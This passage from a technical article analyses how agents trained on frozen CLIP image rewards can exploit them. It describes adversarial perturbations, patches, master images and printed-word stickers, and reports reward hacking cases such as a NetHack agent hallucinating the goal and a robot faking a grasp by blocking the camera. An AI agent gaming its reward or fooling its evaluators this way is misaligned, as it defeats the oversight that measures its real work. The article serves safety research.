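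A second test is more informative about the plain cosine reward. Huang, Erfani and colleagues perturbed one randomly chosen photograph and ranked it among 3,900 photographs by similarity to the target sentence. Its average rank was about 168, ahead of roughly 96% of the collection. But few of those photographs can have shown anything like a flying shark, so we can't tell from the rank whether the perturbed image would outscore a true match.

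Perturbations made for individual images can transfer too, most easily between systems that share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two models that can caption images and that both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their image encoder. Changes of at most 4/255, made to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, also cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. An attacker who knows which public encoder a reward uses can therefore prepare adversarial images without access to the reward. Averaging the scores of several CLIP encoders may also protect a reward less than expected, because a single pattern can fool many of them at once.

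### Patches

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or pasted, optimized to dominate a model's output wherever it appears. It covers only part of the image but can change that part completely. The sum from the worked example shows why this can be enough. A perturbation of 4/255 over the whole image allows a total change of about 2,360, counting each pixel value's full range as 1. A patch over 5% of the image covers 7,526 pixel values. If they start at mid-grey, each can change by half its range, for a total of about 3,760. The approximation is inaccurate for changes this large, but it shows that a small patch can change pixel values by at least as much in total as an invisible perturbation.

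Huang, Erfani and colleagues made universal patches with the same pool of encoders. The strongest patch removed 96.0% of the nine unseen encoders' accuracy on average, and 99.9% on ImageNet. They penalized larger patches instead of fixing the patch size. The penalty was three times as high in the run with 16 encoders, whose patch removed only 49.9%, so some of the difference may come from a larger patch rather than the larger pool. The patches were also untargeted, so these results show that a patch can hide what is in the picture, but not that it can raise the score for a chosen prompt.

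The patches were pasted into image files, and the test did not vary the viewing angle or lighting, so the 96.0% for CLIP does not apply to printed patches. A printed patch must still work after the printer has altered its colours and it has been photographed from an angle or in poor light. The usual method is to optimize the average score over many simulated views, so that the pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. Printed patches have fooled ordinary image classifiers since 2017, when researchers at Google used one to make a classifier label a banana as a toaster.

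### One image that fits many prompts

A single image can also score high on many prompts. Freiberger and colleagues call such images CLIPMasterPrints, after synthetic fingerprints that each match many people. To make one, they chose a list of prompts and repeatedly adjusted the image to raise its lowest cosine similarity with any of them.

Three methods were used to raise the CLIP score. The first started from random noise and followed the gradients, with no limit on how far the pixels could change. The second started from an existing picture and changed no pixel value by more than 15 steps. The third used no gradients or weights. It searched the inputs to an image generator's decoder, the part that turns a compressed code into a picture, and kept the codes whose pictures scored best. This required far more trial images.

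The table covers two of OpenAI's encoders. The second column is for images made to match the ten painting titles, on the version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images. The other columns are for images made to match 25 ImageNet classes, on the standard ViT-L/14. These columns give the share of real photographs that the fooling image outscored, with each photograph scored against its own class name.

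| Method | Cosine with the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 target classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Gradients, within 15/255 of a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| No gradients | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 74.0% |

The last column shows that the effect spreads to prompts nobody optimized for. Freiberger and colleagues also tested this with specific terms under four general words, including "dog" and "musical instrument". Images optimized for half of the terms scored only slightly lower on most of the other half. An image that already scores high on a goal prompt would therefore probably still score high if the prompt were reworded.

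Comparing prompts does help against a master image, because such an image raises the scores of rival prompts along with the target's. The master image made from noise has a cosine of 0.55 with the title of the *Mona Lisa* and 0.54 or 0.55 with the other nine titles. In a softmax over the ten titles at a temperature of 0.01, it gets only about 18% for the *Mona Lisa*, while the real painting gets more than 99%. Under the plain cosine reward, the master image would score 0.55 and the painting 0.32.

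Newer encoders have the same weakness. The method with a bound of 15/255 also produced images that clearly outscored real photographs on SigLIP and on BLIP, another model trained to match images with text. But on one of OpenAI's convolutional encoders, the fooling images scored no higher than ordinary matching photographs.

### Why real photographs leave room at the top

Even with a perfect caption, real photographs rarely score far above 0.3. The reason is the separation between image and text embeddings mentioned in the first section, known as the modality gap. A common measure, used in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), is the length of the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

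$$\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf v_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf t_i\Big\|$$

where $\mathbf v_i$ and $\mathbf t_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and its text.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* traced it to the start of training, when two encoders with random weights each place their outputs in a different narrow cone. CLIP's loss then keeps the cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap still appeared in an experiment that removed these starting conditions and other suspected causes, and concludes that the contrastive loss itself creates it.

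CLIP's training loss doesn't require high cosine similarities, so it doesn't push the similarity between a photograph and its matching text toward 1. The encoder is also trained only on images that people have put on the web, so training doesn't prevent a more unusual image from being closer to the texts than any photograph is.

The toy vectors, whose third coordinate stands for the gap, show how this can inflate a reward. The standing robot's embedding was $(0.30,\,0.10,\,0.95)$. Suppose a perturbation lowers the third coordinate to 0.80 and keeps the ratio of "robot" to "kneeling" the same. The other two coordinates must grow to keep the vector's length at 1, so the embedding becomes about $(0.57,\,0.19,\,0.80)$.

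| Image | Plain cosine | Goal-baseline reward, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Robot standing | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Robot standing, perturbed | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Robot kneeling | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The perturbed image gets about 1.5 times the cosine reward of the kneeling robot, although it looks no more like kneeling. Goal-baseline regularization with full projection removes the gain in this example because the perturbed image is no further along the line from baseline to goal. A perturbation that raises the "kneeling" coordinate would still increase the reward.

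Freiberger and colleagues tested the role of the gap by halving the distance between the centres of the two clusters of embeddings. The fooling images they had already made for 25 classes then outscored only 1% to 3% of the real photographs. New images made for the altered encoder outscored 39% to 63%, still well below the original 98% or more. The gap therefore explains a good part of why master images score so high, but not why small perturbations work, since ordinary image classifiers have no text embeddings and are vulnerable to them too.

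Closing the gap completely may also make CLIP less useful. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), nearly all earlier attempts to remove it made the encoder worse at matching images with texts. For this reason, Freiberger and colleagues moved the clusters only part of the way.

They also tried screening images before CLIP scored them. A classifier trained to recognize images made by the second method classified 99% of test images correctly. The test images came from the same procedure as the training images, and none were designed to evade the classifier.

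### Encoders trained on perturbed images

The main defence is adversarial training, which finds the most harmful perturbation of each training image within the bound, then trains the encoder to give the right output despite it. For CLIP, this means fine-tuning the image encoder after its normal training while keeping the text encoder fixed.

The first such method for CLIP was TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it adjusts the encoder to reduce

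$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\text{CLIP}_I(x+\delta),\mathbf t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(\text{CLIP}_I(x+\delta),\mathbf t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\mathbf t_k$ is the embedding of the name of class $k$. The perturbed image should stay closer to its own class name than to the other ImageNet classes. The original version used a bound of 1/255 and two attack steps per image. As *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) recounts, Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten steps and fewer passes through the data.

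Because TeCoA trains only with ImageNet's class names, it can distort the encoder's response to other texts, and a goal prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" is one of those. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid this by using no text or labels at all. Their loss compares the perturbed image's embedding with the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\text{CLIP}_{\text{new}}(x+\delta)-\text{CLIP}_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2$$

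If two image embeddings are close, their cosines with any text embedding are provably close too. A small training loss therefore limits how much a perturbation can change the reward, whatever the goal prompt. But training makes the loss small only on average, on ImageNet photographs and against perturbations found in ten attack steps, so it doesn't guarantee that limit for a new image.

The table shows the accuracy of ViT-L/14 in percent, averaged over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The number after each name is the training bound, in units of 1/255.

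| Encoder | Clean images | Attack within 2/255 | Attack within 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

These attacks were untargeted, but Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA print a sentence of the attacker's choice. They succeeded on all 150 combinations of image and sentence with the original encoder, even at 2/255, but failed every time at both bounds with either encoder trained at 4/255.

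Newer methods improve on these figures but still lose accuracy on clean images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduces TRAG to address a limitation of FARE, which penalizes shifts of the image embedding equally in every direction, although only some directions affect how well the image matches a text. TRAG makes small changes to the text encoder's input for each ImageNet class name, records which way the text embedding moves, and penalizes shifts of the image embedding most heavily in those directions. On ViT-L/14 with a bound of 2/255, TRAG reached 70.8% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under attack, compared with 69.1% and 45.0% for FARE on the same 16 collections.

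Accuracy falls as the bound grows, both on clean images and under attack. Cui and colleagues trained and tested TRAG at several bounds on the smaller ViT-B/32, whose original version scored 65.6% on clean images. With a bound of 1/255, the TRAG version scored 63.7% on clean images and 44.4% under attack. With a bound of 4/255, it scored 54.6% on clean images and 22.2% under attack.

Adversarial training also reduces performance more on some kinds of images than on others. On satellite photographs, the original ViT-L/14 scored 62.6% in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, but FARE scored only 25.4% after training at 2/255 and 18.3% after training at 4/255. A simulated robot on a bare floor doesn't look much like an ImageNet photograph either, so adversarial training might make the reward for such scenes harder to fool but uninformative.

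Yang and Zhou's cosine similarities show more directly than accuracy how much a perturbation adds to a reward. At 4/255, their targeted attack brought the average cosine to 0.24 for FARE and 0.19 for TeCoA, compared with 0.43 for the original encoder. Part of the difference may come from a change in the encoders' scores on unperturbed images. At 64/255, far beyond the training bounds, the averages for FARE and TeCoA rose to 0.38 and 0.32.

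When attacks on these encoders raised the score, they were more likely to add recognizable features of the target to the picture. At a bound of 64/255, the target was among the ResNet-50's top five predictions for 29% of the images made against TeCoA and 18% of those made against FARE, compared with about 1% for the original CLIP. For comparison, blending a photograph half and half with a real picture of the target raised this rate by 32 percentage points.

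The protection depends on the kind of change as well as its size. Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested their universal patterns on versions of FARE and TeCoA trained at 2/255. The pattern bounded at 12/255 removed only 13.4% of FARE's accuracy and 6.6% of TeCoA's, perhaps because they had optimized it against encoders without adversarial training. A second kind of pattern, with a penalty on its overall size but no limit on any single pixel value, removed 58.3% and 27.0%. Patches removed 96.2% and 95.8%, about as much as from ordinary encoders. Like a patch, a written word changes a few pixel values by far more than 4/255, so there is no reason to expect training within that bound to protect against typographic attacks.

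## If the encoder is frozen, what can the agent still change?

An agent trained on a frozen CLIP reward can't change how the encoder scores an image, but it can change which image the encoder receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as separate problems. In reward function tampering, the agent alters the program that computes the reward. In input tampering, it leaves the program alone and alters the information that the program receives about the world. For a reward that depends only on the current observation, their notation simplifies to

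$$R_t=R(O_t;\,\Theta^R),\qquad O_t=O(S_t;\,\Theta^O)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $O_t$ the observation. The parameters $\Theta^R$ determine how an observation becomes a number. For a CLIP reward, they are the encoder's weights and the embedding of the goal prompt. The parameters $\Theta^O$ determine how the facts that matter for the task, such as whether the robot is kneeling, show up in the image.

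An agent can tamper with its reward function by influencing the data used to keep training it, which is called feedback tampering. Freezing the weights prevents this because training has stopped. The agent can also edit the reward program or its output, which is called wireheading. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Freezing doesn't protect a weights file from being overwritten, but a simulated humanoid has no action that reaches the file. An agent that controls the computer running the reward would require separate safeguards.

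Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid world, where the reward is the number of diamonds visible in a goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake follows the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles it can see with fakes and walking to the goal area. Holding a picture in front of a camera is also input tampering. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer reflects the facts that matter for the task.

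An agent can also earn undeserved reward without tampering with anything, by reaching a state that the reward function scores too highly. For example, a humanoid can half bend its knees until CLIP scores it as kneeling, without interfering with the camera or the view. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming the reward function, and freezing the weights does not prevent it either.

### The delusion box

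Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied the extreme case of input tampering. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

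Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own observations. The goal-seeking agent, whose utility is a fixed function of its observations, is the closest to an agent with a CLIP reward. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the real task takes $l$ steps, while faked observations can satisfy the goal in $k$ steps. The agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above $2^{k-l}$ to the box existing. For a ten-step task that can be faked in one step, the threshold is 1 in 512.

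An agent that receives its reward as part of the observation also uses the box once the probability exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to leave the box off, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world.

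These results describe what the best possible policy would do, and Ring and Orseau argue for them without giving complete proofs. A trained policy may never find that behaviour. Their delusion box can also turn any observation into any other, which a humanoid in front of a fixed camera can't do.

Using the box has a drawback for the goal-seeking agent, because replacing its observations leaves it unable to see its environment. Everitt and colleagues note that this drawback disappears when the agent and the reward function receive different observations. RoboCLIP's policy reads the simulator's state directly, so blocking the camera would not make the policy worse at controlling the robot.

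*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes an agent that found something close to a delusion box in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent was trained to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and a program checked for success by looking for the Oracle's symbol next to the player. The agent passed this check in 40% of its attempts, far more than researchers had expected, but it did so without leaving the first level. It found and ate a yellow mold, which made the player hallucinate, so nearby monsters changed their appearance at every step until one looked like the Oracle. The agent had changed the symbols that the check read, while the check itself, which was ordinary code, stayed the same.

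### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to remove the incentive to use a delusion box. The agent first learns a model $q$ of the world that explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

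In Hibbard's main example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and earns a utility of 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can also switch on a delusion box that replaces both observations with values of its choice. With the box off, the agent can always work out the third variable because it equals the previous value of one of the observed variables. With the box on, it has to extrapolate from old observations. The world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at every step, so the agent's guesses drift toward chance. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the box off because it expects less utility with the box on.

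The proof covers only this example, and it depends on the world being partly random. In a fully predictable world, the agent would no longer need to observe anything once it had learned the model, so it would lose nothing by switching on the box. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, in a way that will match something in that model. Hibbard (2013) adds in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

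*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that basing utility on states does not guarantee safety, because some state-based utility functions directly favour self-delusion. The argument against using the delusion box holds only when utility depends on the world behind the observations and not on the delusion itself.

A CLIP reward does not meet Hibbard's condition. With the goal prompt fixed, it has the form

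$$R(s)=f(\psi(s))$$

where $\psi$ is the observation function and $f$ gives the CLIP score of an image. The state affects the reward only through the image. The formula contains no actions and no earlier observations, so nothing in it depends on how the image came about.

Suppose a standing robot holds a photograph of a kneeling robot in front of the camera, filling the frame. Hibbard's utility depends on the history, which includes the robot picking up the photograph and moving it to the camera. Under a good model, those actions would imply that the robot is still standing, so the utility would be low. The CLIP reward, however, would be the same as if the camera were filming the scene in the photograph.

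CLIP's embedding captures some information about the world, in this case that the image shows a kneeling robot. But CLIP computes the embedding from a single image, so nothing that happened before or afterwards can correct it. Giving the agent its own model of the world doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent uses that model to predict which actions will lead to high CLIP scores, improving the model also makes the agent better at predicting that the photograph will get a high score.

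Scoring a video instead of a single frame helps somewhat, because earlier frames might show the robot raising the photograph. But the reward still depends only on observations, and the agent may be able to keep the preparation out of view.

Everitt and colleagues reformulate Hibbard's idea as a reward computed from the agent's beliefs. They conclude that this solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when the agent's model is still changing. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A frozen CLIP encoder only accepts images, so it can't take such beliefs as input.

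A designer can partly avoid this problem in simulation. The simulator stores the true state, so the designer can render the robot from several fixed cameras and leave out any object that might block the view. The agent could then no longer fool CLIP with the photograph, but it could still use a pose that CLIP scores wrongly.

### Two early cases

The best-known case of an agent exploiting what a camera can't show involves human judges. OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

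Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the single viewpoint. When a hand moves toward or away from a camera, the picture changes little, so it may not show whether the hand is touching the object. The reward model was not frozen, and the people who trained it were fooled too, so the case is not evidence about CLIP in particular. But any model that scores a single image lacks the same depth information. In FetchReach, a simulated reaching task, a policy later exploited a different vision-language reward along the camera's axis.

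The other case did involve a frozen reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. A convolutional network computed the reward from the game screen, with the score blacked out. The network learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true game score, which let the researchers measure how well the learned reward matched it.

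"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" compares agents trained with a frozen reward model to agents whose reward model kept learning during training. For each game, the reward model from the most successful run was frozen and used to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed.

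When the reward model kept learning, new comparisons corrected such behaviour once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some comparisons were wrong. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models.

The agents could only play the game, so the frames that misled the reward models came from ordinary joystick moves, and no one had computed them in advance. The reward models were far smaller than CLIP and were trained on a few thousand comparisons, so they may have been easier to exploit. But they had been trained on the game they were scoring, whereas a CLIP reward often has to score scenes unlike its training images.

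### Reachable images

A fooling image matters to an agent only if the agent can make the camera show it. The reachable images are those that some policy can bring about through its actions. If $S_\pi$ is the set of states that policy $\pi$ can lead to, they form the set

$$X_{\text{reach}}=\{\psi(s): s\in S_\pi\ \text{for some policy}\ \pi\}$$

The attacks in the previous section searched either all possible images or those within some bound of a starting image. Training a policy searches only $X_{\text{reach}}$, and how much of that set fools the encoder depends on how the agent can affect the image. The table lists the main ways it can do so and the weaknesses each one exposes.

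| Channel | Example | Weaknesses it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing pixels directly | An image generator whose output goes to the encoder | Perturbations, patches, master images and written words |
| Writing or typing on a screen | A phone agent scored on screenshots | Written words, and any picture the agent can open |
| Moving objects into view | A robot among packages and posters | Written words, and patches if someone has made one |
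| Choosing a pose | A humanoid in front of a fixed camera | Misleading poses and missing depth |
| Moving the camera | A Minecraft agent or a mobile robot | Misleading viewpoints, and words or patterns already in the scene |

Image generators have the most control over individual pixels, though their networks make some pixel patterns much easier to produce than others. An agent that operates a phone has less control, but it may be able to type the goal prompt into a search box. If it has a web browser, it can also search for a photograph of the goal and display it full screen. It could also open a published fooling image, although resizing or compression might weaken the effect.

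A robot that moves objects can fool the encoder only with what is already around it. Words are common in homes and offices, and many name the objects they are attached to. Adversarial patches are rare, because someone has to compute the pattern and print it. The robot could bring an existing patch into view, but arranging ordinary objects into a working pattern would require very fine control.

Moving the camera is harder to rule out, because many tasks require it. Everitt and colleagues count turning the head as normal variation if the agent and the reward function share the same view. It becomes tampering only when the change goes beyond what the designer intended, and a designer may not have decided what that limit is. An agent can turn or move closer until a label that was too small to matter from across the room fills the frame. It can also keep the part of the scene that shows the task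 is unfinished out of view.

Rocamonde and colleagues fixed the camera in place for their humanoid, so the agent could not move it. With the same realistic textures, the agent succeeded at kneeling 91% of the time with the original moving camera and 100% of the time with the fixed one, so the moving camera did little harm in this task. However, the moving camera followed the robot automatically, so the policy could move it only by moving the robot.

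### Why pixel noise is out of reach and misleading poses are not

The humanoid shows how little control a robot can have over an image. The standard model in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Rocamonde and colleagues used, has 17 motorized joints. Twenty-three numbers describe its configuration: the 17 joint angles, three numbers for position and three for orientation. If the camera and background are fixed, those 23 numbers determine the image. The encoder receives 150,528 pixel values, so the robot can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images.

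Let $\mathbf u$ be a small change to the 23 numbers. It changes the pixel values by approximately $J\mathbf u$, where $J$ is a table of 150,528 rows and 23 columns that records how much each pixel value responds to each number. The change in the CLIP score is then approximately

$$\sum_i G_i\,(J\mathbf u)_i$$

where $G_i$ is the gradient of the score for pixel value $i$, as before. Someone editing an image file can choose each of the 150,528 changes separately to match its gradient. The robot can choose only 23 numbers, and each of them moves many pixels at once.

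To estimate roughly how much this limits the robot, suppose the 23 directions in which it can change the image have no special relation to the gradients. The robot's best small change would then raise the score by about $\sqrt{23/150{,}528}$, or 1.2%, as much as an unrestricted change of the same overall size. In the previous section's worked example, changing every pixel value by 4/255 added 0.24 to the cosine. If the gradients there are all of equal size, the robot's best change adds only about 0.003.

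More training doesn't remove this limit. A policy that issues 17 motor commands at each of 100 steps issues 1,700 in an episode, but the reward for any one frame depends only on the configuration at that moment. On a physical robot, camera noise and changing light would also disturb a finely tuned pattern, even if the motors were precise enough to produce one.

The estimate doesn't apply to large movements. If a body that covers a tenth of the image moves clear of its old position, about a fifth of the pixel values change. If they change by a quarter of their range on average, the total is about 7,500, or three times the total for the invisible perturbation. These changes also strongly affect the score, because CLIP learns in training to respond to the shapes of bodies and objects. The robot can therefore change its score a great deal, and it benefits if CLIP misjudges some of the poses it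 can adopt.

The criteria Rocamonde and colleagues used to judge their humanoid suggest what such poses might look like. A kneeling robot had to have both knees on the floor, and the raters did not count one that was losing its balance or "kneeling in the air". For crossed arms, it was not enough for the hands to touch. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't reliably tell a robot with crossed arms from one that is just standing. A single frame doesn't show speed, so a robot falling through a kneeling position can look the same as one holding it. Falling would earn little reward over a whole episode because it ends quickly, but a stable pose that looks like kneeling could earn the reward at every step.

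Image classifiers can mislabel familiar objects in unusual poses. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered 3D models of everyday objects in many positions and orientations, and ordinary classifiers mislabelled them in about 97% of the poses. Similarly, Ruan, Dong and colleagues report in *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) that CLIP is still not very robust to changes of viewpoint. But most wrong answers are useless to an agent, which needs a pose that raises the score for its own goal prompt. A high error rate over all poses therefore doesn't show how often such a pose exists, or whether a robot could hold it against gravity.

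### Printed text in a robot's surroundings

A household robot's surroundings may contain objects with text on them that it can approach or pick up. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested what happens when someone places a misleading label in such a setting. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a simulated robot must find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and take it to a given place. The robot's usual object detector, DETIC, does not respond to written words as CLIP does, so they added a frozen CLIP encoder to choose the target. DETIC located the objects, and CLIP scored a cropped image of each one against the goal prompt. An object could become the target if its cosine similarity to the prompt exceeded 0.28.

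This threshold was based on scores in scenes without stickers, where the correct objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and the others between 0.17 and 0.25. The gap is so small that raising the threshold much above 0.28 would make the robot miss the correct objects as well.

The unmodified robot completed only 10 of the benchmark's 1,199 episodes, and in another 49 it did everything except put the object down correctly. Iranmanesh and Liu used only these 59 episodes, so that they could attribute a wrong choice to the attack and not to the robot's ordinary failures. In each episode, they placed a single sticker with the goal object's name on a flat surface along the robot's expected route. The sticker was closer to the starting point than the real object was, and faced the robot as it approached.

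The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8%. The rate was similar in the episodes it could normally complete (7 of 10) and in those where it normally failed at the last step (33 of 49). In 37 cases, it picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the cropped picture of the knife included the text behind it.

In the remaining 19 episodes, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that the sticker's score never reached the threshold, and attribute this to the viewing angle, objects blocking the view, or a crop that did not show the text clearly. They had not optimized the stickers' wording or appearance, so the result does not show how well a more careful attacker could do.

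A single high score could mislead the robot for the rest of the episode. Once CLIP had identified the sticker as the goal, the software stored the label in a 3D map of the home and never checked it again. In several episodes, the robot explored for a few more seconds before returning to pick up the sticker. A CLIP reward given once, as soon as the score passes a threshold, would have a similar weakness, because one misleading frame would be enough to earn it.

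Iranmanesh and Liu report that the stickers scored in the same range as the real objects. An agent rewarded with these scores could therefore get as much reward from a clear view of the word as from a clear view of the object. This fits the earlier finding that images containing only a word match that word about as well as photographs match their captions.

The study is narrower than its success rate might suggest. Its experiments took place only in simulation, and the result depends on a CLIP component that the benchmark's own robot does not have. Iranmanesh and Liu had also fooled EmbCLIP, an existing CLIP-based navigation agent, but that agent does not pick anything up.

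More importantly, people chose the words and placed the stickers where the robot would see them. CLIP selected the robot's target but did not provide a training reward. The robot moved between targets using a fixed program and could not learn to look for text. The study therefore shows that a printed word in the scene can redirect a robot that relies on CLIP, but not that a policy trained on a CLIP reward would discover the word and learn to use it.

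## When will training find a fooling image that is within reach?

Even if an agent could make the camera show a fooling image, training may never teach it to do so. Whether it does depends on how often the agent produces the image at the start of training, how the image's score compares with the agent's other scores, and how strongly training favours high scores. For one idealized kind of training, a short formula combines all three.

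### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training often starts from a policy that already behaves sensibly, such as an image generator trained on pictures from the web. A KL penalty charges the new policy for moving away from that behaviour. Write $\tau$ for one complete attempt at the task, $r(\tau)$ for its reward, $\pi_0(\tau)$ for its probability under the starting policy and $\pi(\tau)$ for its probability under the new one. Training then maximizes

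$$\mathbb E_\pi[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started (weak optimization), and with a small $\beta$ the reward outweighs the penalty (strong optimization).

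To find the best policy, define a candidate that multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward cancels $\pi_0$, and the quantity to maximize becomes

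$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$.

If every attempt with outcome $c$ earns the same reward $r_c$, the outcome's share changes from $p_0(c)$ to

$$p_\beta(c)=\frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

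Adding a constant to every reward has no effect because the constant cancels, so the high baseline of the cosine reward is harmless here too. Only the gap between two rewards, divided by $\beta$, matters. The kneeling and standing robots in the toy example had cosines 0.06 apart, so a $\beta$ of 0.06 would multiply the ratio of kneeling to standing by $e$, or about 2.7.

### Which outcomes become more common

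Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use this formula to predict which failures will spread when a robot policy trains on a visual reward model. Under weak optimization, the growth of an outcome depends on how its average reward compares with the average over all attempts:

$$\frac{\partial\log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}\bigg|_{\beta\to\infty}=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]$$

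An outcome becomes more common if this difference is positive. A fake can therefore spread even if true success scores higher, as long as most other attempts fail with low scores. Luo and colleagues credit Shapira and colleagues with finding the same condition for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

The relevant average covers only the attempts that the outcome can replace. Suppose a robot always walks to either a table holding the real object or a table holding a poster of it. More visits to the poster mean fewer visits to the object, so training will increase visits to the poster only if it outscores the object. If the robot usually reaches neither table, visits to both can increase together.

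Suppose that at first 79% of a policy's attempts are plain failures, 20% are true successes and 1% are labelled fakes, in which the agent shows the camera the right word. The failures earn a reward of 0.2, the successes 0.8 and the fakes 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Fakes | Successes | Failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 20% | 79% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 78% | 15% | 0.71 |
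| 0.05 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.89 |

At $\beta=0.2$, the success rate has almost quadrupled, but fakes have become six times as common, which the success rate alone doesn't show. Successes peak at about 88% near $\beta=0.11$, where the average reward reaches 0.8. With stronger optimization (smaller $\beta$), a success earns less than the average reward, so successes become less common. By $\beta=0.02$, the agent succeeds less often than before training, although the average reward is the highest in the table.

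A standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem. Before training, a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen unsuccessful attempt 98.75% of the time, because 79 of every 80 unsuccessful attempts are plain failures. The reward model mis-scores only the rare fakes, but strong optimization selects them.

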